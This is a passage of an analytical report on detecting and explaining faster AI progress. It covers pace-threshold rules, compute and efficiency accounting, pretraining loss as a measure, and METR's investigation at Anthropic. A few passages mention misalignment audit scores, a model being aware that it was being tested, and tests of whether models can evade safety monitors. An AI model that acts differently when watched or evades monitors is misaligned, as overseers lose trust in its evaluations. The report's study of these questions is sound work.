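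The equivalence holds only if both companies start from the same baseline. Anterola and colleagues used wording from Anthropic's April policy and assumed that the average pace from 2018 to 2024 equalled the pace in 2024. Epoch AI's finding that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024 makes that assumption doubtful. If the pace doubled, five times the later pace would be ten times the earlier one.

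To apply the rule, a reviewer takes the company's newest record-setting model and an earlier one, and calculates

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where C₁ and C₂ are the two models' scores on the ECI and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The company has crossed the threshold if

r / r₀ ≥ 5 and t₂ − t₁ ≥ 3 months,

where r₀ is the baseline trend. If the company's previous record-setting model is less than three months old, the reviewer goes back to the one before it. Anterola and colleagues prefer the ECI to METR's time horizons because it can absorb new benchmarks as old ones saturate.

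They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's internal version of the index. Mythos scored 161 when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. The pace between the two was

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year.

For the baseline they used the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

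(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year.

The ratio is 2.66, well below 5. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6, which breaks the three-month rule, gives a ratio of 3.29. To cross the threshold, Mythos would have needed a score of about 175.

Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so each could be slightly wrong, but an error of a point or two would not change the result. The result does not mean that Anthropic's progress was normal. Mythos scored 10 points above the baseline projection after 134 days, a lead of about seven months. A rule with a threshold of two would have flagged it, but Anthropic's own policy also requires evidence about the cause, which a test score cannot provide.

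### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline affects the verdict much more than small errors in the scores do. Any baseline below 8.7 points a year would have put Mythos over the threshold. On Epoch AI's version of the index, the best models gained 8.3 points a year before April 2024. The two versions aren't strictly comparable because they use different benchmarks, but the figures are close enough to be a concern. The proposal allows a baseline from 2018 to 2024 or from 2024 alone, and the two could give opposite verdicts on a model somewhat better than Mythos.

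A body has to keep its baseline period fixed, whichever period it chooses. Suppose each year's gain is 50% larger than the last. The gains might be 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8 and 50.6 points. A rule that compares each year with the one before would miss this acceleration because the ratio is always 1.5, even though progress in the fifth year is more than five times as fast as in the first. With a moving baseline, faster progress gradually becomes the norm for comparison. A five-year average like the one Chile uses for lithium has the same weakness.

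A rule with a fixed baseline may reveal little about new changes once progress has settled at a permanently higher pace, because it keeps detecting the old change. If the pace rose to six times the baseline and then fell to five and a half, the company would still be over the threshold even though its progress was slowing. A body could publish comparisons with both a fixed period, to show how far the pace has moved, and the previous year, to show whether it is still rising.

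### How a company could pass or fail by accident

The five-times rule depends on release dates, which companies control. If Mythos had scored 175, it would have just crossed the threshold, with a ratio of 5. If Anthropic had waited another 30 days to release it, the ratio would have dropped to about 4.1. Anterola and colleagues recognise this problem and would prefer to use the date a model first became available inside the company. They suggest that auditors may have to check this date, because outsiders often do not know it.

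Delays could also affect the result when nobody is trying to avoid the threshold. Suppose a company works at five times its normal pace for three months and at its normal pace for the next nine, then releases one model at the end. Under the rule, its pace would be averaged over the whole year, giving a ratio of 2. A company that did the same research but released a model every three months would have crossed the threshold.

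The opposite mistake is also possible, because the rule uses only the two end points and does not check that progress was fast throughout the period. With a baseline of 16.4 points a year, a single jump of about 20.5 points in three months is enough to satisfy the rule. A level shift could produce such a jump, and the formula would give the same result as for the first three months of a lasting fivefold acceleration.

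Anterola and colleagues describe their rule as backward-looking. A new model can't help with research until it is built, so its score reflects the help of earlier models. They expect progress to be faster still once researchers can use the new model, so they consider the threshold conservative. But this assumes that automated research caused the increase. If the company instead trained the model with an unusually large amount of computing power, the next model might bring a smaller improvement.

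They suggest that reviewers look for the cause by checking whether scores on tests of AI research are also rising much faster, and whether the company's use of computing power departed from its trend at the same time. If it did, computing power may explain the gain. They also argue that a fivefold pace could justify more safety measures whatever caused it, since defences against cyberattacks and other dangers would have less time to adapt. This is a reasonable argument for precautions, but planners still need to know the cause to predict next year's pace.

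### Delay and false alarms

To see what a body gains by waiting, suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and each score has a typical random error of 2 points. At the end of each period, the body subtracts the starting frontier score from the ending one. It raises an alarm if the pace exceeds 22.5 points a year, halfway between the normal pace and double that pace.

Both scores contain errors, so their difference is typically off by about 2.8 points. Over a year, this puts the measured pace off by about 2.8 points a year. Over three months, it puts the pace off by about 11.3 points a year, which is most of the 15-point increase the body is trying to detect. The table assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that any doubling starts at the beginning of a period.

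| Length of period | False alarms in ten years of normal progress | Chance of catching a doubling at the first check | Extra progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 10 | 75% | 3.8 points |
| 6 months | About 2 | 91% | 7.5 points |
| 12 months | 0.04 | 99.6% | 15 points |

A body that checks every three months would raise a false alarm about once a year, and governments might soon stop listening. Checking once a year almost eliminates false alarms, but if the pace of progress doubled right after one check, the best models would be a year of normal progress ahead of the old trend by the next.

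The five-times rule avoids this problem because only very large changes trigger it. In the same example, the pace would have to reach 75 points a year. Random errors would almost never produce that figure, even over three months, so an alarm would be believable. But the rule would have only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of detecting a doubling at a three-month check. It could suit a law that imposes severe restrictions, where a false alarm would do serious harm. A body that estimates the trend would miss most of the changes it is meant to find if it used this rule.

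Better measurement can shorten the wait. If the typical error in each score fell from 2 points to 1, the three-month check would be as reliable as the six-month check is in the table. In the simulations, too, noise affected the speed of detection more than anything else did. Testing each new model several times, on more benchmarks and with the same software, might therefore give a body earlier warnings than a better formula would.

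None of these tests distinguishes a lasting change from a long burst, however precise the scores. Requiring a fast pace for three months can exclude some shorter bursts, but temporary spending could sustain a faster pace for a year or more.

A body could use the quick test to decide when to investigate, and reserve its verdict until it had evidence about the cause. A false alarm would then take up some staff time rather than lead to a needless restriction on an industry. Google's framework already does something similar for dangerous capabilities. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, and when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response. METR's investigation at Anthropic took about 11 weeks. An alarm at three months followed by a similar investigation would take a little under six months in total, about as long as the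 six-month test, and would also produce evidence about why progress had sped up.

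## What compute, spending and better methods say about whether progress can continue

An investigation into a speed-up can start with the resources behind it. AI models improve when developers train them with more computing power and when they find ways to use that power more efficiently. A body that knew how much each had contributed could ask how long each can keep growing. Economists use the same approach, called growth accounting, to explain why a country's output rises.

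### The accounting equation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a model's capability, C, as

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations in its training run, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Because compute enters as a logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount to capability. If compute grows by a factor g in a year and better methods make each operation worth a times as much, capability rises by

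k × (ln g + ln a).

The two factors are hard to separate because companies often introduce better methods and larger training runs together. The researchers therefore estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. The researchers then attributed the rest of each model's capability to b, which rose by 0.297 units a year among the best models. Since e^(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, a developer needed about a sixth as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

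The best models gained 0.55 units a year in total, with slightly more than half coming from better methods and the rest from compute. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes its title from a finding in Stanford's 2025 AI Index. That rate equals 5.3-fold growth a year, which the equation converts into 0.28 units, roughly the same as the first estimate of compute's contribution.

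The table shows what would happen if the growth of compute slowed.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain from compute | Gain from efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3-fold | 6-fold | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| None | 6-fold | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

If compute only doubled each year while methods kept improving at the old rate, progress would slow by a little over a quarter. A compute shortage may also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. If efficiency growth also fell to threefold, as in the last row, progress would run at about half its earlier pace.

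The equation can also test explanations for a sudden gain. Claude Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend by Anterola and colleagues' figures, and Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute was one of the likelier explanations. A doubling of compute adds only about two and a half months of progress. To gain seven months from compute alone, Anthropic would have needed nearly seven times as much as its trend implied. METR later investigated inside the company and also found that compute had not caused its speed-up.

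These calculations depend on the estimate of k, which is poor. The three LLaMA families gave efficiency gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to 50-fold. Better methods add between 0.1 and 0.5 units of capability a year, so if compute stopped growing, progress might slow by as little as a tenth or as much as four fifths.

### The parallel with productivity

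Productivity statistics raise the same problem. Economists divide growth in output per hour into contributions from better-qualified workers, more equipment per worker, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which they treat as the best sign of lasting improvement. Sytsma compared the United States in 2010–2019 with the years since 2023. The contribution from equipment rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year and the contribution from worker quality rose from about 0.2 to 0.4, while total factor productivity improved only modestly. Most of the increase in productivity growth came from a wave of investment, so it might end when the investment does.

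In AI, compute corresponds to equipment and b is the remainder. The remainder includes good ideas, better training data, training aimed at the benchmarks, and any error in the estimate of compute. If outsiders think a model took three times as much compute as it did, they will use the equation to attribute 0.18 units to compute that came from better methods, or about four months of progress.

### Chips and power

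Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year for long. If it grew 5.3-fold a year, the largest training run would be about 4,000 times bigger after five years.

Chips were already a constraint in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Another step of that size would have taken about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI thought it would use around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. He considered a hundredfold step every two years unrealistic because a company would have to increase its capacity tenfold each year. A step every three years might be feasible, but would still require an ambitious fivefold increase each year.

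Leading companies have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which they cannot do indefinitely. Suppose a company has 10% of the world's AI compute and increases its own fourfold a year, while world supply grows 2.5-fold. Its share reaches half after about three and a half years, and its growth must soon fall to 2.5-fold. The yearly gain from compute would then drop from 0.23 units to 0.15. A body with reliable figures for shares and chip production could make this calculation for real companies and publish a range of dates for the slowdown.

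Electricity may set a tighter limit. According to Space War, the power needed to train the largest models doubles roughly every year. Sytsma cites an International Energy Agency projection that electricity use by all data centres will more than double by 2030, to as much as Japan uses today. If both trends held for five years, the power needed for one of the largest training runs would rise 32-fold, while total data centre use would perhaps double. Developers can use a larger share of that electricity for training for a while, and newer chips do more work per watt, but power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

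### Financing

AI companies may run out of money before they run out of chips or electricity. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. OpenAI did not confirm the figures and replied that its business billings had doubled in the third quarter. Four of its compute contracts total about $710 billion over several years. Spread evenly over five years, they would cost $142 billion a year, almost three times OpenAI's reported annual revenue.

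Investors reacted on 4 December, when shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which sell compute to OpenAI, fell by 9.4% and 12%. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI's president had told staff the day before that revenue would now be the company's main priority.

OpenAI can pay for these contracts only if its revenue grows several times over or if investors cover the difference. Two months of flat revenue do not show that growth has stopped, and a fall in share prices can reverse within weeks. Even if investors withdrew, compute would probably keep growing for a time as builders finished the data centres already under construction. An expert body could therefore use financing as an early warning, reporting, for example, that the compute arriving next year is funded but the compute planned for 2029 is not.

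### How companies divide their compute

A company can also speed up for a while by moving compute from other uses to training. Raising training's share from 20% to 40% doubles training compute without any new chips. The company can double the share once more, to 80%, but that leaves little compute for customers and no room for a third doubling.

In September Anthropic published a first snapshot of how it allocates its compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the figures for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work received 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the research compute that AI agents directed. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model.

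These figures help outsiders judge the company's priorities more than whether its progress will last. A body estimating the trend would want the monthly split between large training runs, experiments and serving customers over several years, because one week in July may not be typical.

### How fast methods improve

Better methods have no such obvious limit, but researchers disagree about how fast they improve. Patel and Han (2026) measured the gains by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times.

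If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold estimate. Patel and Han tested only pretraining with public methods, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth or less of what a leading model might use. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so the experiment probably understates progress at the frontier.

Scale could explain much of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave this way, some of the measured improvement in methods depends on compute continuing to grow, and the table above would understate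 how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, an older accounting study, found that methods had improved quickly but that more compute had contributed even more to performance. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. The two claims are compatible because they cover different periods.

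Kaplan's evidence is that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had generally assumed more. In a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic had earlier said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 39 points higher than that model on Anthropic's internal capability index (AECI). Training compute could still have grown a lot while staying below 10^26 operations. But by the Rosetta Stone equation, even a tenfold increase would account for only about nine of those points, if the AECI rises at about the same rate as the public index.

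Compute remains important. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress even if no single training run came near 10^26 operations. In the equation, this would appear as a slowdown in methods, so a body that relied on it might misidentify the cause.

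It also weakens a tool that governments have relied on. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could once use a company's compute and energy use to roughly predict how capable its next model would be. California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever crossing that threshold.

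### OpenAI's case for pretraining loss

If training compute no longer tracks capability well, pretraining loss might do better, because it reflects both compute and methods. To calculate it, a tester records the probability p that the model assigns to each token of the held-out text before seeing it. For N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A model with a loss of 0.99, the level of GPT-3.5, typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity and measures it on its own computer code. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff explaining that this code has never been public, so the model can't have memorised it.

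In the post OpenAI published in November 2026, Jakub Pachocki argues that loss will stay informative longer than benchmarks. A test that suits GPT-2 is useless for a modern model, but both can be measured on how well they predict text. Loss has also fallen as new abilities appeared. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

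This forecast depends heavily on how fast loss is falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. From there, OpenAI would reach the 0.70–0.68 range in about two and a half to four months at the new pace, or in a year and a half to almost two and a half years at the old one. A government preparing for this would need to know which pace to expect.

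The factor of seven depends on an unusually slow baseline. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were roughly a year apart at most, and then hardly moved for almost three years. The pace in 2026 is at most about twice as fast as that earlier fall. Part of the recent fall may also be delayed progress, since OpenAI was short of chips in 2025 and had found ways to improve its models with less compute.

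OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. Gains from a large investment may not repeat. But Pachocki reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and he thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan's main objection to a speed limit based on loss relies on figures for OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, as does 机器之心.

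| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but doesn't limit how capable it can be.

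Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses advances outside pretraining, so the two agree on the facts but disagree about whether this disqualifies loss as the main measure. Comparing loss with capability is useful for judging whether gains will last. When capability rises while loss stays flat, as at OpenAI from 2024 to 2025, the gain must have come from later stages of training. If loss falls too, the company has a better base model to which it can apply those later stages again.

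Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Loss fell about 2.4 times as fast in the second period as in the first. Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. But seeing a speed-up in both companies' tests makes it less likely that a flaw in OpenAI's test produced the whole effect.

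### Tokenizers, floors and gaming

Changes in how a company measures loss can alter the shape of the loss curve. thezvi notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale. Progress between 2023 and 2024 would have been faster than the curve shows, and the acceleration in 2026 smaller.

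Testers can avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Companies that use the same test and tokenizer can compare results without this step. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test and reported 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of text.

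Loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Pachocki does not know where the floor is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor is at 0.60, but about a quarter if it is at 0.30. As models approach the floor, loss will fall more slowly even if their abilities grow as fast as before, so a flattening curve would not prove that progress had slowed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point by comparing loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

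A binding limit on pre-training perplexity would give companies a reason to make their models' loss look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be very capable and still have infinite measured loss, if it gave the letter Z zero probability. Auditors would catch a trick this crude, but they might struggle to decide whether a new tokenizer or training objective was a legitimate choice. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that making loss look worse would do a company almost no commercial harm, because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a general capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

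A limit could also distort the record that a body uses to estimate the trend. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep discovering better methods while a limit stops them from applying those methods to larger models. When the limit rose, companies could apply them all at once. Capability would then appear to stall and later accelerate, even if research had continued at the same speed throughout. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would prefer one that also restrains the build-up of unused methods.

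Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. In an automated audit of four Claude models, those with stronger base models behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested.

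Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures for unreleased models. This combination would be more useful than loss alone to a body judging whether gains will last, but Kaplan designed it for deciding when companies should slow down, and it doesn't estimate how long the compute or the financing can last.

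### What inputs cannot show

Neither compute nor loss predicted reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, and people found its advantage only by testing the finished system. *A Rosetta Stone* shows that a forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models spread, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. In the accounting equation, a new method raises b only after someone has built a model with it, and past values of b don't show when it will next rise.

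It is just as hard to tell when a method will stop producing gains. Suppose one technique adds 0.30 units a year for two years and then nothing, while another adds 0.30 units a year for ten. Their figures for the first two years are identical. Researchers who know the techniques might be able to tell them apart, but they can be wrong too. In late 2024, news outlets reported that scaling up pretraining no longer worked, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm it a few months later. By the end of 2025, a body watching OpenAI's loss would have had almost three years of nearly flat figures supporting that view, but two months later loss began to fall seven times as fast.

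## What an investigation inside a company found

Outsiders have to infer the cause of a speed-up in AI progress from test scores, published loss figures and guesses about compute. Between August and October 2026, METR studied one from inside Anthropic. Its assessment, published on 5 November, is the closest thing so far to an independent verdict on whether faster progress is real and will continue. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had caused most of the increase. It was much less sure about the future. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence readers would need to check these conclusions.

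### What METR saw

METR's investigators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work added up to about two and a half full-time jobs. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The investigators wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether any bottleneck would stop it from going further.

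Anthropic gave METR its internal benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models on the AECI, its own capability index. It also shared figures on training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the efficiency of training methods, and forecasts for a future model. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide but predefined set of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. According to thezvi, Anthropic also refused to share relevant information in a small number of cases.

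With records like these, an investigator can test explanations that outsiders can only guess at. For instance, Anthropic supplied sample test tasks and the amounts its agents had spent on them. If scores had risen mainly because each attempt cost ten times as much, those records could have shown it. The headcount figures could likewise show rapid hiring.

METR still depended on Anthropic for almost everything. It worked most closely with two employees who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration of research. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. A small team could hardly have done the study in 11 weeks without them, but their help gave Anthropic some influence over how METR understood the data. Chile's copper experts were in a similar position when they heard from the state copper commission before making their forecasts.

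The unreleased models made the biggest difference to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. All three were better than any publicly available model. With them included, a single step up at Claude Mythos no longer explained the data. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

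Comparing released and unreleased models can distort the rate of progress if their dates are measured differently. Suppose a company normally releases a model two months after training it. If an analyst dated the older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, 14 months of progress would appear to fit into 12. Steady progress would look 17% faster, a noticeable error but far too small to explain a doubling.

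### How much faster

METR measured the speed-up in several ways.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The AECI estimate under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The first estimate means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two. METR, quoted by NDTV, says the past year's gain on benchmarks roughly equals the gain from October 2023 to October 2025.

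The 95% interval reflects the uncertainty under one method of analysis. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the ratio varies with the analyst's choices, such as when the faster trend began and which models to count. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.1 would mean 16.5 points, too small an increase to call an acceleration, and a ratio of 2.9 would mean 43.5. Overall, METR judges the lowest values in this range to be unlikely.

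Anthropic's pretraining loss somewhat supports that judgement. Figures Kaplan published a month later show loss falling more than twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous two years. Loss does not depend on which benchmarks a company includes in its index, so an error in the AECI could not have produced both results.

The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is harder to reconcile with the others. Suppose Anthropic's best models and the best models from all developers have both gained 28 points a year since October 2025. The two ratios would then differ only because of the earlier pace, which would be about 15 points a year for Anthropic (28 divided by 1.9) and 20 for all developers (28 divided by 1.4).

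Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how quickly its models were improving, in which case the baseline of 15 is too low and the true speed-up is closer to 1.4. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, so that their scores rose faster than their abilities. In that case the baseline of 20 is too high and the true speed-up is closer to 1.9. A body with access to old models from every company could investigate this by giving them new tests that no company had seen.

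Both figures could also be accurate. If Anthropic was behind its competitors and then overtook them, its pace of improvement would have risen by more than that of the best models in the world. The gains from catching up would end once it took the lead, so the speed-up might not last.

METR's conclusion applies only to what it calls well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR also thought its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates appeared to have increased again recently and the AECI had sometimes understated how quickly models were gaining practical importance.

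The investigators disagreed, but most who worked on the project came to believe in about a twofold speed-up, although they had not expected a substantial one. Other researchers had also predicted less. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Evidence that changes doubters' minds deserves some extra weight, though it would deserve more if outsiders could see it.

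### Why METR ruled out compute

METR had Anthropic's own figures on training compute in many areas of the company's work, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier pace. To explain the new pace, compute would have had to grow considerably faster.

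The accounting equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can be used to estimate roughly how large the change would have been. Historically, compute grew about fivefold a year and contributed roughly half of the yearly gain in capability. If better methods had kept contributing the same amount as before, compute would have had to grow about 120-fold in a year for capability to improve 1.9 times as fast. The estimate of how strongly capability responds to compute is rough, but even if the true response were twice as strong, compute would have had to grow about 25-fold. Investigators with access to the records would almost certainly have noticed either increase.

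Outsiders can check part of this conclusion. Kaplan has since disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is hard to reconcile with a hundredfold increase.

The finding covers only the compute used for training, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI agents use it whenever they work. Some of the speed-up could therefore still depend on Anthropic's ability to pay for more chips, even though larger training runs did not cause it.

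### The case for AI as the main cause

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it called this figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since then.

If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would have contributed 0.72 and other causes 0.18. The pace would fall only to 1.72 if the other causes faded and AI's contribution stayed the same, but to 1.18 without AI's contribution. This assumes that the contributions add up, but better AI might also help researchers make more of a new idea from some other source.

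Research usually becomes harder as people use up the easier ideas, and AI progress has depended on rapidly growing compute. METR therefore reasoned, in part, that a company could speed up substantially without faster growth in compute only if some other input to its research increased a great deal. Anthropic's use of AI for research had increased that much, and the people METR interviewed gave accounts consistent with AI doubling the pace.

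*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how METR ruled out the other explanations for the acceleration. Hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but could not explain why it had continued for so long.

The public version of this part of the argument is weak. Anthropic's acceleration had lasted about a year, and a breakthrough can raise the pace for longer than that. The earlier acceleration from reasoning models lasted at least 20 months. A company might also make several unrelated improvements in a row and then run out. METR may have seen evidence against these possibilities, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

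Staff told METR's investigators that AI mainly assisted people and that few contributions were fully autonomous. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### The reports of twelvefold productivity

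Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than the index showed. In interviews and informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express adds that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered these answers very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, people had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

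Even if the employees were right, Anthropic's progress could have only doubled. Suppose half the time between an idea and a better model goes into work that AI makes 12 times as fast, while the other half goes into training runs and other steps that it cannot shorten. The overall speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) = 1.85.

An infinitely fast assistant would raise this only to 2. In this example, further progress would require shortening the steps that AI had not yet affected.

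The change between the two polls may be more informative than either result alone. If employees exaggerate by about the same proportion each time, the exaggeration cancels out, and a doubling suggests that the newer model helps more. But the two groups polled may have differed, and people using an impressive new model may exaggerate more.

### Whether the speed-up will last

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the 11-week investigation as more detailed information arrived, so it was not confident in its assessment. Another month of evidence could easily change that assessment again.

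Commentators have tended to drop this caveat. For example, thezvi wrote that there were no clear bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell which ones had seemed serious or what changed the investigators' minds.

Finding no bottleneck is also weaker than finding that the doubled pace will continue. If Anthropic returned to its 2024 pace, its models would still be improving and METR's statement would still be true. METR was more concerned that better models would speed up research even further. It saw a significant risk of this, but did not forecast what the pace would be a year later.

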